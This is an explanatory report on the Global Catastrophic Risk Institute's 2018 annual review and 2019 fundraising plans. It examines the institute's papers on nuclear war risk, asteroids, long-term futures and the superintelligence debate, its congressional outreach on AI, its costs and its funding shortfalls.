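# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review of 2018 and plans for 2019

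## What is GCRI, and what did it publish at the end of 2018?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonpartisan think tank in the United States. Its staff study events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide and look for ways to make them less likely or less damaging. Seth Baum, its executive director, and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. Near the end of 2018, Baum published a summary of the institute's year, with plans for 2019 and an appeal for $1.5 million. Four longer posts on GCRI's website gave the details. Baum then pointed readers to all of this material from the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers.

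### Founding and structure

Baum and Barrett met through the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading academic and professional society for the study of risk. In *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Baum traced GCRI back to a conversation he and Barrett had at the society's 2010 annual meeting. When someone on the Forum asked why they had started a new institute instead of joining an existing one, Baum replied that they hadn't seen one that could do the work as they thought it should be done, covering all the catastrophic risks together and analyzing them rigorously.

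GCRI at first set out to lead a large community of people concerned with catastrophic risk while also doing its own research. When it was just over three years old, it announced in its *February Newsletter* that it was changing direction because its research had gone farther than its community building. On the Forum, Baum said GCRI's biggest mistake was getting caught up in "an ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects". GCRI's remedy was a framework that Baum and Barrett called integrated assessment, in which researchers study all the global catastrophic risks together to examine the overall risk and the opportunities to reduce it.

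By 2018 Baum was GCRI's only full-time worker. Barrett, the director of research, and Robert de Neufville, the third member of the leadership team, worked part-time. GCRI had no central office. Baum's summary, now titled *2018 Annual Report* (2018), counts this as an advantage because GCRI could work with people anywhere in the world, including senior people, who are often settled and reluctant to move. Having no office also saved money, which almost certainly mattered to an institute this small.

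Legally, GCRI is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs rather than a separate charity. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs is a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that extends its tax-exempt status to smaller projects and handles their administration for a fee. Donors to GCRI can therefore deduct their gifts from their taxes, and GCRI needs no accounting department. The fee in 2018 was 6.5%, which Baum called very low and gave as one reason to think that donations to GCRI would accomplish a lot.

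### What GCRI works on

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Baum and Barrett give nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as examples. The term covers more than human extinction. A nuclear war would still be a global catastrophe if hundreds of millions of people survived it in a colder world with failing harvests and a broken economy.

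GCRI is best known for risk and decision analysis, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and using the estimates to compare possible actions. GCRI gives the example of building more nuclear power, which could lower the risk from climate change but raise the risk of nuclear war. To judge whether this makes the world safer overall, an analyst has to estimate both risks and how much nuclear power would change each, then see which change is larger. GCRI uses the term "cross-risk" for work that compares several catastrophic risks or examines an action that lowers one and raises another.

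The calculation is hard to do because global catastrophes are rare, so there is little data to count. Baum has described the analysis as less computational and more interpretive for that reason. GCRI, although built around this method, also conceded that it is often best to concentrate on simpler decisions that don't need the numbers at all. But it insisted that many important decisions, including the one about nuclear power, do need them.

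In late 2018 GCRI sorted its work under seven topics, three of which are specific sources of danger: artificial intelligence, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Its AI work studied the people and institutions that build or influence the technology and, to a lesser extent, the ethical values that designers might program into it. This included the public argument over artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities at most tasks. On nuclear war, GCRI specialized in the risk perspective, which it thought the large field of nuclear policy had neglected. Nanotechnology here mostly means atomically precise manufacturing, which assembles goods from individual atoms and molecules and so far exists only in crude form. GCRI said hardly anyone else was still studying its long-term consequences.

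The remaining four topics cut across the dangers:

- Aftermath of global catastrophe concerns the survivors, and whether they would keep or rebuild civilization.
- Cross-risk evaluation and prioritization covers how to divide money and attention among the risks, and what to do about technologies that lower some risks and raise others.
- Risk and decision analysis is a topic as well as a method, because GCRI was trying to work out when the analysis is worth its considerable cost.
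- Solutions and strategy is about turning research into measures that people in a position to act might really adopt. Much of this runs through what GCRI calls outreach, its word for direct contact with officials, companies and others who can use its findings.

These headings overlap a good deal, and GCRI described the topics as closely interrelated. For example, a study of whether survivors of a nuclear war could farm belongs under at least three headings.

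AI was the largest of the seven topics in 2018. GCRI attributed this to funders' interest and an abundance of good opportunities, and expected AI to remain the largest in 2019. But GCRI called cross-risk evaluation its "conceptual heart", and that topic had never attracted significant funding. The balance of GCRI's work in 2018 therefore reflects in part what donors would pay for, and doesn't show which risks Baum and his colleagues thought most important.

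### The changes of November 2018

GCRI gave the seven topics their own web pages that autumn, as part of a wider reorganization that Baum announced in its November 2018 newsletter. He wrote that the reorganization was meant to align GCRI with its current work and plans.

GCRI also abolished the titles of Associate and Junior Associate, which it had given to outside affiliates, some of whom did substantial work. Roman Yampolskiy, an Associate, gave talks on AI safety, and Steven Umbrello, a former Junior Associate, drew Baum into nanotechnology, a subject Baum admitted he had been neglecting. GCRI then created a Senior Advisory Council. Baum described its three members, Gary Ackerman, John Garrick and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as distinguished experts in the field and experienced leaders of risk organizations who had already been advising GCRI informally. Garrick was helping with the question of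 when risk and decision analysis is worth doing.

On paper, this replaced a broad group of collaborators with a small group of counselors. In his summary of the year, Baum instead presented the overhaul as an improvement to GCRI's mentoring, by which he meant long relationships with younger researchers that often led to joint papers and reference letters. He described the overhaul as unfinished, and GCRI also promised further changes soon in its newsletter.

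### The documents and their dates

Six texts followed within weeks, five on GCRI's website and one on the Forum. Baum must have published the review between early November and the December newsletter. The November newsletter listed his November 7 talk as upcoming and didn't mention the review, and in the December issue GCRI called it "our new blog post".

The order of the texts is clearer than their exact dates. GCRI's website lists its newest posts first, and the listing shows that the post on topic plans came before the one on organization development, followed by the finance post and then the review. The post on accomplishments also came before the finance post, and the Forum notice came last. Both the review and the finance post have an added line about a $250,000 donation, which GCRI announced as a gift from Gordon Irlam for its work on AI. The original text of the Forum notice already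 mentions the gift, so Baum wrote the notice after the money had arrived.

The companion post on accomplishments reviews 2018 under four headings: research, outreach, mentoring and organization development. In the opening lines, Baum calls the year productive, but only "relative to our current rate of funding". Funding is already the theme here, even though this is the only one of the four posts whose title refers solely to completed work.

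The post on topic plans has a few paragraphs on each of the seven topics, explaining why it matters, what GCRI had published on it and what might come next. GCRI described the post as an overview of what it could work on, much of which might run past 2019. What it chose would depend on funding and on which projects looked most promising. Baum wrote the post with funders in mind and urged them to treat any of the seven topics as worth supporting. It is also useful to other researchers because it records where GCRI thought the open questions lay.

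Baum made the full case for what he called "scaling up" in the third companion post, which covers organization development. He meant that GCRI would go from about 1.5 full-time workers to a full-time leadership team of three, and then hire more people. GCRI opened the post by saying that it "may now be at a turning point", after years spent learning about the risks and its own best role. Baum also used the phrase "scaling up" in the review, in the newsletter and on the Forum.

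In the finance post, Baum described the funding GCRI had been operating on, why it had not raised more, and what $1.5 million would pay for. He addressed part of the post to funders who might hesitate to give GCRI more money than it had ever handled before. GCRI asked them to consider how much it could do with the money, and asked all readers to keep its small budget in mind when judging its accomplishments.

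The review condenses all four. It has sections on accomplishments, plans and funding, each of which begins by referring the reader to the longer posts. The review is enough for someone who only wants to know the argument, but testing it requires the companion posts, because the review gives most topics a single sentence.

Baum first published the review under the title "Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising". The newer heading, "2018 Annual Report", matches the reports that GCRI issued in later years, and the 2018 review is now the earliest on GCRI's list of them. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) still called the 2018 texts "a series of blog posts". The old title was more accurate, because people expect accounts in an annual report and the review has no statement of income and spending. Even the finance post gives the 2018 budget only as a range, $100,000 to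 $150,000. The Forum notice gives a more precise figure of around $140,000.

### A report and an appeal in one

The title no longer includes the word "Fundraising", which matters because the review was both a report to GCRI's supporters and a request for roughly ten times its annual budget, to be spent over three years. Baum chose what to include, and he had the most to gain if readers believed his claims that GCRI's people were leaders of their field and that their outreach had had a tangible impact on the conversation about AI policy.

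GCRI's admissions call for the same care as its boasts. It said openly that it was accomplishing much less than it could, and blamed this mainly on a shortage of money. One would expect that explanation in a fundraising appeal whether or not it was right. It may well be right, since a staff of one and a half people can do only a limited amount of work, but accepting it also means accepting most of the case for donating.

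Baum recognized a version of this problem. Funders sometimes asked GCRI which other organizations deserved support, and GCRI acknowledged that it had a conflict of interest in answering while its own work was short of funds. The conflict is surely no smaller when GCRI assesses itself. Claims that an outsider can check, such as whether a paper exists and where it appeared, deserve the most trust. Claims about private conversations with congressional staff are much harder to verify.

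### The Forum notice and its correction

*Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, GCRI's notice on the Forum, is only a few paragraphs long. Baum wrote it for a community that includes donors and fellow researchers, many of whom care about value for money. He opened by reporting that GCRI had produced six papers and run a major outreach effort to the United States Congress with about 1.5 full-time workers and around $140,000. He called this unusually cost-effective.

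Baum later added a note to correct that opening claim, saying that the six papers were separate from the outreach and apologizing for any confusion. He had mentioned both in one sentence that ended with "on national security dimensions of artificial intelligence", and the ending could apply to both. Readers could think that GCRI had spent the whole year on a single project about AI and national security, with six papers to back up its talks in Congress. The research Baum described in the review was on other subjects, including nuclear war and asteroids, so readers can't judge the quality of the congressional work by the papers, or conclude from the outreach that anyone in government used the papers.

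Baum closed the notice by asking for ideas, criticisms and suggestions, in the comments or by private email. The notice's page on the Forum shows no comments and a score of 11 from readers' votes.

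## What did GCRI say it achieved in 2018, and what supports the claims?

GCRI supports its claims about what it achieved in 2018 with its six papers and its talks in Washington about AI and national security. Two of the papers are about nuclear war, two about the public debate over artificial superintelligence, one about the long-term future of civilization and one about asteroids.

### The nuclear war papers

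GCRI believed its two nuclear papers contained "the most detailed nuclear war risk models ever published in the public domain". The first, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), begins by explaining why counting past wars is little help in estimating how likely a nuclear war is. One nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of one in 72 per year. But the United States invented the bomb in the middle of that war, when no one else had one to retaliate with, so nothing quite like it can happen again. There were also later incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, and these suggest a higher rate.

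The alternative is to break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to leave evidence. Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied four quantities: the yearly rate of events that could set off such a crisis (0.06), the chance that such an event leads to a crisis (0.33), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. There were no historical data on the last two, so Hellman tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. For this one scenario, his figures give anything from about one war in 5,000 years to one in 200, a 25-fold range.

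Baum and colleagues tried to cover every way a nuclear war could start. Their basic equation is:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(threat) + λ(false) × P(false)

λ(threat) is the yearly rate of events that could provoke a state into a deliberate first strike, and P(threat) is the chance that such an event does. In the second term, λ(false) is the rate at which a state wrongly concludes it is under nuclear attack, and P(false) is the chance that it then launches what it thinks is a retaliation.

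The first term covers six scenarios, in which a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war escalates either intentionally or inadvertently. The second term covers eight scenarios. In four of them, a nuclear weapon explodes outside any war and a government blames another state. The cause can be an accident at home or abroad, an unauthorized launch or a terrorist group. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a weather rocket, a human error or a technical fault.

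The paper also lists 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such collection. In October 1962, a bear intruding at an air defense site in Minnesota led to the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear bombers headed for the runway before anyone sorted out the mistake. Other entries are much less alarming, such as the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist. The paper reports no incidents for two of its 14 scenarios.

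They didn't estimate the probability of nuclear war because they thought any figure would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. Estimating probabilities from past incidents requires judging how close each one came to war, and experts disagree about that. For example, by some accounts Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, but the submarine's communications officer later said the crew had never been close to launching it.

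The main finding is qualitative. Eleven of the 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, and deterrence should work best in the other three. This is a decent reason to worry about accidents, but the count means little, because an analyst could merge the four kinds of false alarm into one, or split them into ten, without changing the danger. Baum and colleagues accept that they would need probabilities to judge how reliable deterrence is.

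The description "most detailed" seems fair for breadth, although the paper's literature search found only a handful of earlier studies, one of which Barrett and Baum had worked on themselves. The new model has less depth than its predecessors, and the paper says that it gives less detail on any one scenario because it covers so many. The 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and a colleague follows a false alarm through three successive conferences in the American chain of command, with a separate probability at each step. The 2018 model leaves those steps out.

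GCRI issued the study as a working paper, which doesn't necessarily involve peer review, and it contains some errors. The study dates the Israeli attack on the USS Liberty to 1968 while placing it in the Six-Day War of 1967. It also says that Henry Kissinger, who was Richard Nixon's adviser, sent President Johnson a memorandum about bombing North Vietnam. These errors don't affect the model, but they matter somewhat for the incidents, because any later estimate would be based on them.

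Baum and Barrett's second working paper covers the harm a nuclear war would do. *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum 2020) describes a model with five branches, one for each main effect of a nuclear explosion: heat, blast, ionizing radiation, the electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics, and how people perceive the event. Each branch runs from the explosion to its eventual effects on human lives, and the model includes links to global warming and pandemics. When he announced the paper, Baum most emphasized secondary effects on infrastructure, the world economy and human psychology, which he thought other people often overlooked. The model can't estimate the overall risk without a probability from the first paper.

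### The long-term future and asteroids

GCRI made its boldest claim about *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, which Baum wrote with a large group that included researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper sorts civilization's possible futures over millions, billions or even trillions of years into four types. Civilization could stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change radically through new technology or spread into space. The paper concludes that civilization is unlikely to stay as it is indefinitely, if only because of eventual changes to the Earth and the Sun.

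The paper bears on whether preventing human extinction should take priority over preventing catastrophes that leave survivors. Suppose a nuclear war kills most of humanity. If the survivors rebuild within a few thousand years, the loss is terrible but brief on a scale of billions of years, and extinction would be far worse. If they never rebuild, the war is much closer to extinction in severity. GCRI said the paper "breaks major ground" on this question. An outside reviewer, who assesses AI safety organizations for donors each year on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it had a strong claim to become the default reference on the subject.

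The paper gave researchers a better way to ask which kind of catastrophe deserves priority, and that may well count as groundbreaking. It didn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how well survivors would fare, which GCRI planned to study in 2019.

Baum's asteroid paper in *Natural Hazards* reviewed what earlier analysts had assumed about the consequences of an impact for people, focusing on the threshold at which a collision becomes a global catastrophe. Baum (2026) summarizes the result as high uncertainty even about asteroids, the best understood of the global catastrophic risks. Astronomers can count asteroids, track their orbits and calculate the energy of an impact, but they can't use physics to predict how well farming, trade or governments would hold up afterward. Even an asteroid too small to threaten the world could start a war if a government mistook the explosion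 for a nuclear attack.

GCRI meant this as a wider point about uncertainty. If no one can say how large an asteroid must be to endanger civilization, precise figures for nuclear war or AI deserve considerable suspicion. That makes it easier to defend the nuclear paper for not giving a number.

### Two papers on the superintelligence debate

In GCRI's *October Newsletter*, Baum compared arguments about AI risk with arguments about global warming. In both cases, the danger comes largely from highly profitable industries. He wrote that many researchers had studied the climate debate in detail, but hardly anyone had studied the AI debate. He tried to start that research with his two papers.

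In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Baum asked whether companies and researchers could exploit doubts about superintelligence to protect their funding and avoid regulation. He compared this with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, where businesses had promoted doubt about inconvenient science. He judged most skepticism about superintelligence in 2018 to be honest disagreement, but thought companies could easily use it politically because the subject is so uncertain and there are many sincere skeptics to quote.

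In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum surveyed research on misinformation from psychology, political science and related fields and applied it to AI. He divided the remedies into those that stop a false claim from spreading and those that correct it afterwards. He considered prevention especially valuable because corrections often fail.

Baum ran no survey or experiment for either paper, and the arguments in both depend on how closely AI resembles the other cases. The Forum reviewer found the danger of motivated skepticism plausible, but complained that virtually all the bad actors in Baum's examples were right-wing groups. The reviewer also thought Baum should have discussed regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. This criticism is fair because a company might gain by exaggerating a risk as well as by playing it down. GCRI said these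 papers "open up a major new line of research and outreach", but in 2018 that was a forecast that depended on whether anyone pursued the work.

### The talks in Washington

GCRI called AI and national security its largest outreach activity of the year. The US government was just starting to treat AI as an important security issue, and Baum thought that people who joined the discussion early could have a lasting influence on policy. GCRI's staff took part in "numerous discussions with senior US congressional staff and other policy insiders" and helped other specialists in AI and catastrophic risk do the same. Baum claimed "a tangible impact on the AI national security policy conversation", mainly by raising concern about harmful unintended consequences of AI.

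Baum claims only that a conversation changed, not that a law or a budget did, and he gives readers no way to check this. He names no staff member, office or committee, gives no dates, and cites no text whose wording changed. He refers to "numerous" discussions but doesn't say how many. Readers also can't tell whether the staff who worried about unintended consequences at the end of the year were already worried at the beginning.

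GCRI reported in its newsletters that its people took part in two invitation-only workshops in Washington early in 2018. Barrett attended one on military and security uses of AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Baum gave a talk on AI at one hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. These events make it more believable that GCRI could get policy people to listen, but attending think-tank workshops doesn't show that it influenced them.

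Other organizations recorded some of GCRI's activity that year. *International Workshop on Quantifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, from the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, lists GCRI as a sponsor of a meeting of about 30 specialists in Los Angeles in September 2018. This source isn't fully independent, because the institute is named after John Garrick, one of GCRI's senior advisors. The meeting also had nothing to do with Congress.

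Jared Brown's appointment as GCRI's special advisor for government affairs suggests that GCRI was serious about government outreach. According to GCRI's *March Newsletter*, he had until recently worked at the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to Congress, and knew the government's emergency management and homeland security work well. But he joined in March 2019, after the 2018 talks, so his experience isn't evidence of what those talks achieved.

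A defense act that became law in August 2018 set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The review doesn't mention the commission, and GCRI's conversations with congressional staff that year don't show that GCRI influenced its creation.

A year later GCRI explained that outreach often takes place in private conversations "and therefore cannot be reported in full". That is reasonable, since congressional staff would probably stop talking to an institute that published what they said. But GCRI gave a partial account in the same report, saying that it had contributed to discussions about the design of an international panel on AI proposed by France and Canada, and had drawn on its knowledge of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Baum could have given that much detail about 2018 without naming anyone. Without such detail, the claim of tangible impact is plausible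 but unsupported.

### What did the papers cost?

Baum claimed that GCRI was unusually cost-effective. The simplest test is to divide its whole budget of about $140,000 by the six papers, which gives about $23,000 each. This is an upper limit because it assumes that none of the money went to outreach. If outreach took half the money, each paper cost about $12,000.

The number of papers is also debatable. In its 2018 newsletters, GCRI announced at least two more, one on nanotechnology and one on a disagreement between the AI experts Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. With eight papers, the ceiling falls to $17,500.

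GCRI's budget leaves out some of the real cost of its work. GCRI didn't employ most of the people who worked on the trajectories paper, and Baum was working for less than the market rate. Had GCRI paid him a normal salary, the same papers would have cost more without being any better. In effect, GCRI's staff and their collaborators were donors too.

More importantly, dollars per paper measures output. A paper lowers the risk of catastrophe only if somebody acts differently because of it and the change makes the world safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much larger AI safety group, published almost nothing in 2018 because it had decided to keep most of its results private, and it expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It would score very badly on cost per paper, but that score wouldn't show whether its work made AI safer. GCRI's good score likewise doesn't show whether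 its work reduced the risk from nuclear war or AI.

GCRI quoted the Forum reviewer, an outsider who had called its budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". The comment comes from the reviewer's assessment of 2017 and refers to that year's spending of about $117,000, so it doesn't apply to the six papers. The reviewer repeated the praise a year later, but observed that Baum seemed to have done a large majority of the work. The reviewer also claimed no expertise in nuclear war and asteroids, the subjects of three of the six papers.

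Adam Gleave, who had won a lottery to decide where a pool of donors' money would go, was impressed by the nuclear work and gave GCRI some of the money. He also advised it to aim for quality over quantity. GCRI told the reviewer that it had made changes to do this. In 2019, when it had fewer publications, GCRI said it had been writing more slowly to keep standards high and might have been too cautious.

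### Papers or persuasion?

The Forum reviewer whose endorsement GCRI quoted judged organizations by their papers and set outreach aside, and so gave GCRI no credit for a major part of its 2018 work. The reviewer did this partly because papers are much easier to assess, and because it was hard to tell who was responsible for the large growth in interest in AI safety. The reviewer also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers through good technical work. On this view, governments won't adopt useful policies until leading researchers agree on what is needed, and attempts to get AI regulated may turn those researchers into opponents.

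Baum wrote that GCRI's impact was "limited less by our understanding of the risks" than by its ability to turn that understanding into action, and he thought this was true of the whole field. His reason was that the people and institutions that affect catastrophic risks often have little motivation to reduce them. If so, someone has to take good research to the people who can act on it. GCRI later added that talking with them also keeps its research relevant to them, though by July 2026 Baum was worried that giving expert advice directly to officials leaves out ordinary citizens.

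Credit is hard to assign, so readers have good reason not to accept Baum's claim about Congress on trust. But that difficulty isn't evidence that the talks achieved nothing, and a donor who counts only papers will tend to favor organizations that write a lot. The fear of alienating researchers applies more to campaigns for regulation than to the work Baum described, making national security staff more aware of what could go wrong with AI.

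But GCRI's own nuclear paper gives a reason to doubt the claim that understanding was no longer the main constraint. Baum and colleagues wrote that they couldn't say which policies would do most to prevent nuclear war, because no one had properly quantified the probabilities. More research on that risk was plainly needed, at least for choosing between policies. They could still recommend better relations between nuclear-armed states and a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons, which officials could pursue without waiting for those probabilities because both should help in nearly every scenario.

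## What shortfalls did GCRI admit, and what did it plan for 2019?

GCRI wanted to do more research and get more people to use it, but it couldn't pay its leaders to work on this full-time. For several years it had operated on $100,000 to $150,000 a year, used up its funds each year and "had no financial stability". Baum often took far less than the market rate to keep the institute running, and occasionally took outside jobs. Barrett and de Neufville needed the income, so they spent most of their working time on other jobs, which didn't focus on catastrophic risk.

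The shortage also made GCRI less efficient. Its staff did tasks that would have been better outsourced, and they spent a relatively large part of their time fundraising.

### Why was GCRI so short of money?

GCRI gave four explanations for its difficulty raising money. The first was what it called a chicken-and-egg problem, in which donors give large sums to organizations that are already large, so a small one can't get the money it needs to grow. GCRI also said that few funders support work on global catastrophes. The National Science Foundation and other American government programs generally prefer risks they consider more likely and less speculative. The Department of Homeland Security had given GCRI some money, but the grant program was limited and no longer active. Funders that do care about catastrophes almost always pay for work on a single risk, whereas GCRI specializes in working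 across them. Finally, Baum wrote that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser" and was trying to improve with advice from colleagues.

Figures from the time partly support this. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and was forecast to reach $10.5 million in 2017. The figures are rough and cover only organizations that explicitly worked on the danger from superintelligent machines, and the forecast was "a very loose guess". GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, only part of it on AI, and that total was roughly 1% of the forecast.

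By 2018, then, a lack of funders was a weaker excuse for AI than for other risks. Baum wrote in his summary that the recent growth in funding made him more optimistic about raising money. But most of the new money had gone to technical research. AI Impacts reported that budgets for AI strategy, the category that includes GCRI's work, grew by only about 20% in 2016, while budgets for the whole field doubled. The same survey described GCRI as the main long-standing strategy center, but much smaller than the group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

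The chicken-and-egg problem is only part of the explanation. AI Impacts, a research group that worked only on AI, spent just about $90,000 in 2018, on two part-time employees, and still had just over $400,000 in hand for the following year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge covered several risks, as GCRI did, and had a budget of around $1 million a year. Apparently a group could be small or work across risks and still raise a decent amount of money, but GCRI was small, worked across risks and had no university behind it.

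GCRI had chosen that last condition. In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum explained that universities push researchers to publish as much as they can, which leaves little time for talking with decision makers. This was one reason he and Barrett stayed independent. GCRI may well have lost some donors by staying independent, though Baum doesn't list this among his explanations. GCRI also generally declined to pursue grants that would have taken it too far from catastrophic risk. Both choices are defensible, but GCRI was responsible for them and for its fundraising. An outsider can't tell how much more a better fundraiser would have brought in. Baum said GCRI had never raised more than around $200,000 in a year.

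### Doubts about the work itself

Baum made most of his admissions about the research in the post on topic plans. One concerned GCRI's analysis of AI risk. In earlier publications, GCRI had built models from arguments in existing literature. It then began interviewing experts for details missing from the literature, but the interviews took so long that it began to question whether they were worth it. GCRI planned to finish the current round and see what it had learned before deciding whether to do more analysis of this kind.

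This was part of a broader doubt about risk and decision analysis, which Baum called "somewhat controversial in our own minds". Probability estimates should be reliable, meaning that events an analyst calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Analysts can test this for car crashes but not for a catastrophe that threatens civilization, because none has happened.

GCRI acknowledged that if nobody uses an analysis, "we may just be wasting our time and our funding". Even a good analysis may go unused because officials sometimes have to decide before an analyst could finish, have no money for the work, or don't want it. Many government agencies are also expected to deal with local, near-term and likely problems, so an official who is personally worried about a global catastrophe may be unable to act. Baum admitted that he had spent too much time on analysis and too little with decision makers.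 He also blamed funders, since much of GCRI's money had been strictly for research.

Baum's remedy was to work in stages. An analyst first does a small, simple study to learn how hard the problem is and whether anyone wants the answer, and then decides whether to continue. Sometimes the small study is enough. For example, if saving energy and building wind farms can cut emissions more cheaply than nuclear power, no one needs to calculate how much nuclear power raises the risk of war. This is sensible advice, and the AI interviews show how much work it can save. But the analyst still has to judge when to stop, as he conceded.

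GCRI had found "remarkably little interest from funders" in comparing risks to learn which most deserve attention. Baum thought the funders were mistaken, because a little research could improve some very large decisions. His view has some merit, since a donor who has already settled on AI or nuclear weapons has little reason to pay for a study that might recommend the other. But donors also have a reasonable basis for hesitating, because GCRI itself described how hard the numbers are to get.

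Baum admitted that so few people worked on long-term nanotechnology that a journal published GCRI's main paper on the subject, which he wrote with Steven Umbrello, after one peer review instead of the usual two or three. Journals had also asked Baum to review Umbrello's other papers, which he said people would generally consider inappropriate because the two worked so closely together. Baum gave these examples to show that the field needed more people, but the single review also means that the paper received less scrutiny than published papers normally do.

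Much of this is missing from the short summary. Baum left out the slow interviews, the single reviewer and his own record as a fundraiser. He also didn't mention that the cross-risk work had never received significant funding, though he did say that funders prefer single risks. He reduced the doubts about risk analysis to a line about developing best practices, with a link to the full discussion. He also described the paper on civilization's long-term future more modestly in the topic plans, as "more of a research agenda than a final set of conclusions", than in the summary, where he wrote that it "breaks major ground".

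A donor who read only the summary would have thought that other people caused almost all of GCRI's difficulties. A summary has to omit things, though, and Baum linked to the longer posts, so the omitted material wasn't hidden.

The summary mentioned GCRI's conflict of interest in advising funders. GCRI presented this as a reason to donate, since with proper funding it could advise them more freely. Funding of $1.5 million would help for three years, after which GCRI would presumably need to approach many of the same funders again.

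### What did GCRI plan to do about AI?

GCRI wanted to find measures that the people who build and govern AI would adopt. It therefore planned to study three groups: the computer scientists who develop AI, the companies, universities and governments that support or constrain them, and the intellectuals and activists who shape the public debate. GCRI would examine what these people were doing and where it might lead, look for ways to improve the outcome, and then take its ideas to them. It hoped to draw on social scientists' work on other risks, especially climate change.

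The reasoning comes from Baum's earlier paper about two factions, one worried about AI's present harms and the other about its long-term dangers. Baum saw reasons for special concern about long-term catastrophe but argued that it is often more useful to join debates about present-day AI, because people are making the important decisions there. For example, a company that won't discuss superintelligence may still discuss the safety of a product it sells now. The Forum reviewer had doubts about the paper's call for the factions to unite, because persuading the first faction to stop criticizing long-term worries seemed about as hard as converting it.

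If GCRI keeps only measures that make sense to AI companies, it may leave out some that are necessary but expensive for them. Baum answered in the topic plans that ideals with "academic appeal" don't reduce the risk if nobody carries them out. That is true, but the measures companies accept may still not reduce the risk enough.

GCRI named four areas in which it saw especially good opportunities:

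- **Cooperation on ethics and safety.** Developers may cut corners if each is afraid that a rival will finish first. GCRI wanted to apply research on collective action by scholars such as Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and pastures without ruining them. It would combine this with Baum's survey of actual AI projects.
- **International security.** Governments were becoming interested in what AI meant for relations between states, and GCRI thought its background in nuclear weapons would be useful here.
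- **The United States government.** GCRI was already following federal activity on AI closely and had contacts in Washington through whom it could contribute.
- **Debates over AI risk.** This would continue the work on skepticism and misinformation.

Ostrom's work is a promising source, but it fits AI imperfectly. Fishermen who share a bay can usually see the stock declining and have years to adjust their rules, whereas AI developers might not notice they have gone too far until it is too late to change course. Secrecy also makes it harder for AI developers to check on one another.

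GCRI also meant to complete its risk analysis of AI and do a little work on AI ethics. The central question in the ethics work was whether people should decide which values to program into an AI or let it learn them by observing humans, and possibly other animals. Baum had argued in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* that programmers who let an AI learn values still have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them when they conflict. GCRI admitted that the ethics work was somewhat tangential, since colleagues elsewhere had stronger backgrounds in philosophy, and didn't expect it to become a significant focus.

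### The other six topics

GCRI had already published a lot on nuclear war and wanted to spend 2019 discussing that work with people who could use it. The easiest task was advising others in the catastrophic risk community, who already sought its advice. GCRI also wanted to ask policymakers how their plans would change if they considered damage to the world economy and nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. Most policymakers rarely consider these effects because they assume that any nuclear war would be so terrible that the only sensible policy is to prevent it.

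The most ambitious idea was to change the international argument about disarmament. As Baum saw it, one side wants fewer weapons because weapons make a war more destructive, and the other wants to keep them because they make a war less likely. Risk depends on both probability and severity, but each side addresses only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's arsenals bring a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that would kill a billion people, for an average of one million deaths a year. Deep cuts might reduce the deaths in a war to 200 million but weaken deterrence. If the yearly chance of war rose to 1 in 400, the average would fall to 500,000 deaths, and disarmament would make the world safer. If the chance rose to 1 in 100, the average would be two million, and disarmament would make the world more dangerous.

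Baum hoped that both sides might agree to favor whichever policy kept the world safer in these terms. Such an agreement would be a real advance. But the answer depends entirely on how much disarmament changes the chance of war, and GCRI had just published a long paper on that probability without estimating it. Both sides could accept the method and still disagree about the probability.

GCRI questioned whether anyone should draw attention to nanotechnology, which might lower the risk from climate change but increase the risk from AI. If it does more harm than good, the neglect Baum complained about is useful. GCRI therefore recommended a relatively small investment at first, preferably in people whose work doesn't attract much notice, so a prestigious institution could be the wrong place for it. Baum was still confident that the subject needed a few more researchers, if only to review one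 another's papers.

GCRI planned to study how well survivors of a catastrophe would manage and what others could do in advance to help them. It said it was one of the only groups working on this question, though the question wasn't a major focus for GCRI either. GCRI also planned more cross-risk work. Besides nuclear power, it gave the example of using nuclear weapons to deflect asteroids. A government that keeps weapons for this purpose may protect the Earth from a rare impact but make nuclear war more likely.

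The last two topics mostly combined work from the others. GCRI planned to write guidelines on when risk and decision analysis is worth doing, and to press the rest of the catastrophic risk community to be more practical.

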